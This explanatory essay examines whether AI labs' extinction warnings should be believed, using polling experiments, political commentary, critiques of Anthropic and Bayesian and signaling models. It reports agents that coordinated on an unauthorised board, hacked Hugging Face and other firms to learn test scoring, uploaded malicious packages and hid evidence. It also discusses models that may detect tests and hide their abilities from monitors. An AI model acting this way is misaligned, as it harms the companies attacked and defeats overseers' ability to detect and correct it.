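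On the whole they did not. The headlines about extinction worked as intended, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on the ratings of immediate harms were mixed:

| Study | What participants rated about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
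| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. After the adjustment, only the increase in the first study clearly passes.

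Only the 0.42-point drop in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce it, and its unadjusted figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so any drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms was probably small. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing immediate harms.

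These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures, where attention is limited. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that spends four of its ten hearing days on extinction has only six left for other dangers, however much its members worry about them. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. A better test of Kayser-Bril's claim would compare what editors published and what legislators debated before and after a prominent warning, allowing for what they would have done anyway.

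The American elections of November 2026 offer a rough test of whether warnings about extinction distract voters from present harms. They came two months after Coxon's posts, when extinction had rarely had so much publicity. Voters still "widely rejected" the expansion of data centres, according to the notes for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's own podcast, which suggests that concern about a present harm had survived the scare. Bender and Hanna complained instead that leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". Later that month Bender warned that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks, as The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026) reported. The distraction claim is more plausible for politicians and officials than for the public, but nobody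 has yet tested it on them as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested it on the public.

### Whether AI systems can have goals

The warnings Seymour criticises draw on an argument he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI system could become very capable without becoming good, and training could give it a goal its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so the system would have a reason to hide its goal, copy itself elsewhere and gather resources.

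Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. It is a fixed function that takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next word. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the function to reduce its "loss", a measure of its errors. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so it is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. This calculation does not refer to survival or power. Researchers may call reducing the loss a "goal" for convenience, but Seymour thinks that the people giving the warnings then treat this figure of speech as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

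Seymour's description fits a language model on its own better than it fits an agent. Developers make an agent by running the model in a loop. A program carries out the commands in the model's output, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The model does not change, but the text, files and messages accumulate and shape what the agent does next. He says a language model has no "active persistence over time", but an agent can follow a plan for hours. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, not just for predicting words.

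The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were of this kind. METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that they left tens of thousands of messages and tried to cover up what they had done. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, an important store of shared software. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, though OpenAI called their actions "benign".

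Whether the agents had goals in Seymour's sense makes little difference to the companies they broke into. A chess program feels no desire to win, but its opponent can best predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to. Bostrom's argument requires only a system that reliably finds ways to reach an end, including ways its makers did not want. The Hugging Face agents did this when OpenAI gave them a test to pass, breaking into another company's computers and hiding the evidence.

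Seymour has a stronger argument when he says that describing a system as having goals predicts its behaviour only "in a range of tested circumstances". The agents' apparent interest in the scoring came from the task they had been set. The attack did not show that they had a lasting aim of their own, or that they would resist being switched off in other settings. Futrelle acknowledges that they did not display superhuman intelligence either, although Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

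Other sceptics make narrower claims that the break-ins do not refute. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 and thinks constant talk of it has made AI's real harms worse. Yet he defends Coxon against personal attacks and values Coxon's posts as testimony about what people inside the labs believe.

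The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, blames the companies for the incidents. Boyan Milanov, its senior research scientist, faulted them for not following standard cybersecurity practice. The institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommends established risk assessment methods. Better isolation might well have kept the agents in, but an engineer assessing the risk would also want to know why hundreds of them worked together to get out.

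These events are harder to explain for critics who say that AI does not work than for critics who say that companies use it carelessly. A model can be unreliable in a hospital and still be good at breaking into computers. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and has ceded the debate to the right.

### The same suspicion on the right

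People on both the left and the right have argued that warnings serve the companies. The Obsolete Newsletter noted that the argument first became popular among critics on the left, but by December 2024 the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance were using versions of it. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023) had already compared the investor Marc Andreessen with Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of Big Tech. Andreessen warned that the regulation the doomers wanted could create a "cartel" of government-approved AI companies. Like Whittaker, he linked AI to older disputes about social media, but he concluded that everyone should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

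Distrust of the companies' motives does not settle whether Andreessen or Whittaker is right about regulation. Critics on the left want regulation because they think AI is already harming workers, patients and people who live near data centres. Those on the right who oppose it think those harms are small, or that regulators would do more damage than the companies.

The two camps also disagree about what the warnings achieve. Sacks thinks they produce regulation, and he can point to SB 53, the Californian law that Anthropic backed. Kayser-Bril can point to von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules to support his view that warnings prevent regulation. Both could be right about their own examples, but then neither view holds for AI companies' warnings in general.

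## The case for believing the warnings and distrusting the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders believes the AI labs' warnings about their technology and concludes that they should not be in charge of it. On 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. He wrote that if the companies' leaders "acknowledge that they are losing control" of the technology, it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

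People who reason this way can largely agree with Sacks and Seymour about who benefits from the warnings. They treat the companies' interest as a reason to put someone else in charge, not to doubt the danger.

### Sanders, the populist right and the safety researchers

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill on 23 September. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part is vague, since existing models already outperform people at many mental tasks and fall short at others. Developers would also have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy it. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*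 (2026) that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Several lab employees endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

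Sanders objects to AI's owners as well as its dangers. He does not want to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and he would presumably still object if a superintelligence did exactly what its owners told it to do.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator on the populist right, wants restrictions on AI that stop short of a ban. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release, partly to find out whether people could lose control of them. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference the same month, Hawley attacked transhumanism, the ambition to overcome human limits with technology, as an enemy of ordinary working people.

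Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, went further than Hawley. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He has long accused Silicon Valley's billionaires of techno-feudalism, and Walker notes that Bannon and Sanders are also allies against data centres.

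Organisations have formed the same kind of alliance. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the campaign group Pause AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions.

Safety researchers outside the labs worry mainly about a technical problem. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, believes that if AI systems improve themselves unsupervised, people will "lose our ability to monitor, understand or control them". A reliable way to align a superintelligence would remove Aguirre's main objection, but Sanders would still object to a few billionaires owning it, and Hawley to it taking people's work. Public ownership would partly satisfy Sanders but would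 not address Aguirre's concern. The allies can therefore agree more easily on stopping or testing a system than on what should replace the companies.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, technologists and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. The signatories write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" while using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

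Frank reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. Some signatories, including the leaders of PauseAI, want frontier development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, who also signed, founded e/acc, a movement that wants development to go as fast as possible. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed, and so did Joe Allen, who has covered transhumanism for Bannon's programme *War Room*. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but were all alarmed by a company that had come to see its own power as good for the world.

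The list also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long thought fears of an AI takeover exaggerated, and Gary Marcus, who dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030. They could sign without believing Anthropic's warnings, because signatories only had to agree that its conduct did not match them. The range of signatories is therefore evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not much evidence about the danger. People can also use the phrase "self-serving regulation" to make opposite complaints. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict for its competitors, whereas the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

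The charge about self-improvement has the best support, much of it from Anthropic itself. In September Amodei wrote that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The next month Anthropic filed a prospectus disclosing that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 90% of its own code, and that the company "may imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. These details come from the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's executives of having "two faces", one for the public and one for investors. But a prospectus is public, so in this case Anthropic told both groups the same thing. A leaked 2023 investor pitch, which promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", fits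 his accusation better.

The weakened pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Such a promise matters most when a pause would be most expensive, and dropping it gave outsiders less reason to rely on Anthropic's remaining promises.

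Anthropic's record on regulation is more mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute, it would not back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions. A leak in October 2026 showed that it had drafted a federal bill that would override much state law. Yet *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) found that no lab had pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic had backed state laws and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release.

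Amodei had answered most of these charges a month before the statement appeared, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed nine actions by Anthropic that seemed to conflict with its warnings, including its $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on automating AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) published the exchange. Amodei called the deals and the research spending ordinary business, defended the change to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He also listed steps that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delayed release of its model Mythos. On 30 November, after the statement, he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least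 six weeks.

A company that only wanted to look safe could have found easier ways to do it, so Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but weaker evidence that it cares enough. Mowshowitz, who follows the labs closely and fears what they are building, thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Soares on Anthropic's stated beliefs

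Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed the statement and set out his own argument the next day. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, starts from the fact that leaders of AI companies say they believe there is a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building them by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether this could ever be a good enough reason, but he is confident that anyone who relies on it takes on an even greater duty to do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*". He thinks Anthropic has not done so.

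Some of Soares's evidence concerns Amodei's candour. In September Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he, in Hubinger's phrase, earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, a description Coxon rejected almost immediately. Amodei had been plainer a year earlier, when he put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. A leader who wanted governments to intervene would have good reason to repeat that figure on national television.

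The labs' leaders have also avoided endorsing proposals to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories of the statement that Bannon signed, but no leader of any of the three companies. Amodei did sign the July 2026 letter asking for government support for tools to pace AI development. Those tools might change the circumstances Soares complains of, but Anthropic could keep building in the meantime.

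Soares's standard is very demanding. A company that did everything in its power to change the circumstances might have to spend its whole budget on lobbying, and Amodei can reasonably reply that the company would then have no products and soon no influence. But some of what Anthropic has done would fail even a less demanding standard. Its draft bill would stop individual states from acting, and a lab that wants governments to act has no obvious need to seek such a law.

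Even if Soares is right about the inconsistency, a cynic would conclude from it that Amodei does not believe his own warnings, while Soares would conclude that Amodei should act on them. Amodei's conduct alone cannot settle which of them is right, because people often fail to act on sincere beliefs, particularly when acting would cost them a great deal. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion each on paper on the first day of trading. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave them with an average of more than $5 billion each.

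### Whether a cautious lab should build first

Anthropic has described its position as "a calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, an internet forum commenter, quoted to attack it. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He told Calvin that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, and that this worked far better from the front. In another comment on Calvin's list, the company said "you can't do safety from second place".

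This argument has some merit. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long and mostly hostile analysis by the anonymous writer CA23, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's.

Whether Anthropic's bet makes the world safer depends on how it affects its rivals. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival builds superintelligence first and 10% if Anthropic does, and that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first. Its presence then lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 17%. But if competition from Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, and the risk from them rises to 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%. Above 25%, the world would be safer without Anthropic. If rivals copy its safeguards instead,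 the overall risk falls below 17%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so people's estimates depend partly on how much they trust Anthropic.

Critics also question the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. Any single lab may be right that the others would carry on without it, but this can't be true of all the labs together, and each lab that joins the race gives the rest another reason to hurry. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei flatly said others would go ahead and ruled out trying to do very much about it. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down together partly answers this objection.

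A cautious lab also has to use its lead to make AI safer. CA23 thinks Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. That would leave very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) argues that employees who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to excuse compromises on safety. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned about three months before the statement appeared, does not doubt that its founders were sincere or that Amodei cares about the world. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating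 it, and eventually came to think that pushing ahead was desirable. Coxon had made a similar complaint. Fortune reported that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Zarkesh's account is the most damaging of these criticisms because it does not require anyone at Anthropic to be greedy or dishonest. It also means outsiders can't rely on the staff's sincerity as a safeguard, since sincere staff may be the most convinced that their company has to win. A defender could answer that plans should change when circumstances do, and that a lab that had stayed behind the frontier might have had no influence by 2026.

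### Why reassurances get less credit

People who hold this view believe a lab's warnings but doubt its reassurances. The Future of Life Institute, for example, quotes Hubinger's 10% estimate without his reassurance about current models, which makes Anthropic seem to be admitting to an immediate danger.

It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a reassurance than for a warning, whoever gives it. A lab can show that AI could cause a catastrophe by finding one plausible way for it to happen, but to show that the risk is low, it has to address every plausible way, including those nobody has thought of. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends eight main claims to support its conclusion about misalignment. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment missed by testers is very unlikely, and that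 safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

Such claims support each other only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of each of three failures: a model has dangerous hidden abilities, it is badly misaligned, and monitoring misses what it does. If these are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But a model that can detect tests might hide both its abilities and its aims, and behave well whenever it detects a monitor. If the three failures always came together, the chance of all three would be one in ten. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

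Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document. In October METR published its own assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

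Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

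Anthropic can point out that the independent experts in this review agreed with its conclusion, and its critics can point out that the same experts did not think its argument established that conclusion. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than either point. They were reassured by the models' limited abilities, and that reassurance stops applying as the models improve, whereas good safeguards might still work on a more capable model.

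METR has found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's reassurances about a different risk, that AI might take over so much research that progress becomes dangerously fast. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

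Anthropic has sometimes had to take back a reassurance. After its agents hacked other companies, it wrote to Congress that a "misconfiguration" explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei told Calvin that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's risk report contains less flattering material, which makes it harder to dismiss as public relations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through several of the lapses the company disclosed there, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

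Outsiders still have to take much of the evidence on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can "cleanly" verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims have a clear structure, but one of them is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which no test could confirm. Even evaluators with good access cannot always publish what persuaded them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers to move faster. That concern is reasonable for a lab that fears a race, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement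 of evidence that the public cannot see.

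## How to weigh a claim from a speaker with an interest

People who cannot see the evidence behind a safety claim have to decide how far to trust the speaker. David Sacks, Richard Seymour and Nate Soares all point to what AI companies stand to gain, which is reasonable, because a speaker's interests affect how far we should trust what they say. Some listeners go further and reject the claim because of the speaker's interest, a mistake called the genetic fallacy. A dealer who says a car has new brakes wants to sell the car, but the brakes may still be new.

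The source of a claim matters only when the speaker's word is part of the evidence. If a lab publishes a program that breaks into a web browser, anyone can run it, and the lab's motives have no bearing on whether it works. If the lab says only that an unreleased model can break into browsers, listeners must rely on its word and should ask how likely it would be to say so if the claim were false. People sometimes consider the source even when it is irrelevant. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged fallacies in comments with labels such as "human" or "AI". Who wrote a comment has no bearing on whether its reasoning is fallacious, but the labels biased participants' judgements, even though many participants used AI often and knew computers well.

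### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should change someone's mind. Suppose A and B both think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into power grids. The lab then warns that it does. Both think the lab would give this warning 90% of the time if the model had the capability. A thinks the lab would also give it 10% of the time if the model didn't, while B suspects marketing and puts that figure at 60%.

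The rule works most simply with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25 to 1, and the warning changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the capability is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. For A it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which gives new odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. For B it is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which gives new odds of 0.375 to 1, or about 27%. A and B are now 42 percentage points apart, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

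An independent evaluator then tests the model and gets a positive result, which is eight times as likely if the capability is real as if it isn't. Multiplying their odds by eight gives A odds of 18 to 1 and B odds of 3 to 1, or about 95% and 75%. A second independent test of the same strength would raise these to about 99% and 96%. With enough good tests, their opinions of the lab hardly matter. But if the evaluator had relied on records that the lab selected, the result would partly repeat the lab's claim, and a ratio of eight would be too high.

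| Observer | Chance of a warning if the capability is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | After the warning | After the warning and one positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 69% | 95% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 27% | 75% |
| Someone who thinks the lab always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% | 67% |

If someone thinks the lab would warn whatever it had found, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning leaves the chance of danger at 20%. A cynic who started at 20% should therefore stay there rather than drop to 5%, because a motive to warn can make a warning worthless as evidence but cannot make it evidence of safety. To justify a drop, the cynic would have to believe that the lab warns *more* readily when there is no danger. This could happen if the lab's lawyers suppressed news of real dangers while its marketing staff advertised imaginary ones, but the cynic would need evidence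 for it beyond the lab's wish to sell AI.

The lab's silence is also evidence for B. On B's figures, the lab would stay silent 10% of the time if the capability were real and 40% of the time if it were not, so silence should lower B's estimate that the capability is real from 20% to about 6%. Anyone who thinks a lab exaggerates danger therefore learns more from its silence than from its warnings. An explicit reassurance is harder to interpret because the lab may have a separate motive for giving it, as Anthropic had when it wanted the government to let it switch Fable 5 back on.

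### Discounting a speaker's words

In *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973), the psychologist Harold Kelley described how people explain events, including how they judge motives. Under his discounting principle, people give one possible cause less weight when other possible causes are present. Pirok (1983) wrote in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* that many studies had supported the principle.

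Suppose a chief executive warns about AI, and a listener sees two possible motives, sincere belief and a wish to attract investors. Before the warning, the listener gave each motive an independent 50% chance of being present and thought either would be enough to produce the warning. The warning rules out the possibility that both are absent, so the chance of sincere belief rises to 67%. If the listener then learns that the executive does want to attract investors, that chance falls back to 50% rather than to zero, because the executive could have both motives.

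People may discount an interested speaker's claim too much. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, proposed that people look for causes until they have enough to explain an event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. Their participants did this less when they were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting. If Shaklee and Fischhoff are right, someone who attributes an executive's warning to a forthcoming share sale may never ask whether the executive also believes it.

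### Statements against interest and costly signals

A statement deserves more weight when the speaker stands to lose by making it. American courts accept some second-hand statements of this kind if the original speaker cannot testify, because a reasonable person would not say something so damaging to themselves without believing it. In the worked example, an observer who thought a warning would hurt the lab might put the chance of a false alarm at 2%. The likelihood ratio would then be 45, and the warning would raise the observer's estimate of the chance of a dangerous capability from 20% to 92%.

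It is often hard to tell whether a warning serves an AI company's interests, since the same warning might attract investors, frighten customers and bring on regulation. A personal sacrifice, such as Jacob Coxon's departure before his Anthropic shares vested, is better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that the claim is accurate.

Economists study sacrifices of this kind as costly signals. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains the idea through Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Employers cannot see how able a worker is, but they can see a diploma. If able workers find a diploma easier to get, they may study long enough to set themselves apart, while less able workers decide the higher wage isn't worth the effort. If a diploma were equally easy for everyone to get, less able workers would get one too, and employers would learn nothing from it.

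The same reasoning applies when a lab delays a model and says that it is dangerous. Suppose a reputation for honesty is worth $1 billion to any lab. A delay costs $2 billion if the model is safe but only $600 million if it is dangerous, because the delay avoids lawsuits and a recall. Only a lab with a dangerous model would gain by delaying, so the delay is strong evidence. If the delay cost $600 million in either case, both kinds of lab would do it and it would be no evidence. An expensive act such as Anthropic's six-week training delay is therefore strong evidence only if a lab bluffing about the danger would not find it worthwhile.

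### What an interested adviser can convey

Essays and posts take little effort to write, and economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey through cheap talk when the adviser's interests only partly match the listener's. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in one of the paper's proofs but confirmed the theorem.

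In a simple version of their model, the danger of an AI system can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A lab knows the danger but wants the rules 10 points stricter, perhaps because stricter rules would hurt its competitors. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rules and its own target. If the government believed exact figures, a lab whose system scored 40 would report 50. The government can work this out, so it will not believe exact figures.

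The lab can still credibly say whether the danger is "low" or "high", where low means below 30. The government sets the rules at 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, if it hears "low", and at 65 if it hears "high". A lab whose model scores exactly 30 wants the rules at 40, which is 25 points from either, so both messages suit it equally. The lab does better by saying "low" if its model scores below 30 and "high" if it scores above 30, so it has no reason to lie, but the government learns only a rough category. If the lab wanted rules only 2 points stricter than the government does, instead of 10, its messages could distinguish up to five categories. If it wanted them 25 or more points stricter, it could convey nothing.

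A listener who distrusts a lab can therefore reasonably accept a rough warning but ignore its exact figures. However, the government in this model knows which way the lab is biased and by how much. Observers who disagree about the direction of the bias, as Sacks and the Center for AI Safety do about Anthropic's, will correct the same statement in opposite directions.

Sobel also describes ways to get more information from an adviser with an interest. The listener can ask for comparisons. A lab that exaggerates every danger may still be believable when it says its model is more dangerous in hacking than in biology, since it gains little by reversing the order. The listener can also consult two people who both know the facts. If their biases are small enough, the listener can give both a reason to be honest by responding to any disagreement between them in a way that neither wants.

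Proof is better still, although it is easier to prove that an ability exists than that it goes no further. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least at a certain standard but cannot prove that she plays no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Likewise, a demonstration can show that an AI model has at least a certain level of hacking ability, but not that it has no more. But a successful demonstration does not depend on the speaker's word, so outsiders could test Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos without first deciding whether to trust the company.

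When speakers can prove their claims and cannot lie, listeners can learn from their silence. Those with the best news have a reason to prove it, then those with the next best news do, and so on, until listeners assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. They would likewise suspect a lab that could prove its safeguards worked but chose not to. This reasoning is weaker when a lab has other reasons not to publish, as Anthropic said it had when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment.

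### How politics affects the judgement

In the worked example, people have to estimate the 20% and the false-alarm rates for themselves, and politics could influence either estimate. One way it could do so is through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they already want. An opponent of regulation might settle on B's 60% because it makes the warning easy to dismiss. Someone who wanted to break up the technology companies might settle on A's 10% because it makes the warning useful.

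Little (2019) models mathematically how wanting to hold one belief can distort related beliefs, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. People who want to think well of a politician may also come to think that newspapers criticising that politician are biased, because the two beliefs support each other. By the same reasoning, someone's distrust of Anthropic could be a result of their opinion about AI rules as well as a reason for it.

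One possible motive for doubting a problem is dislike of the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that many Republicans doubt climate science because they object to the policies that usually come with it. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then read about a remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the remedy relied on the free market, such as new green technology, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In another experiment, on violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

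The experiments in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) were small, with samples of 120 to 188 people. If the climate sample divided evenly by party and remedy, each group had between 30 and 47 members, and the 33-point difference among Republicans has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It may also have an innocent explanation, that participants took a proposed carbon tax as a sign that the statement came from political opponents and trusted it less for that reason.

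If solution aversion applies to AI, people on the right who favour deregulation will find a warning less believable when it comes with a call for licensing than when it comes with a call for private insurance. Critics of Big Tech might find a warning less believable if the proposed remedy were to give a trusted lab more public money and fewer competitors.

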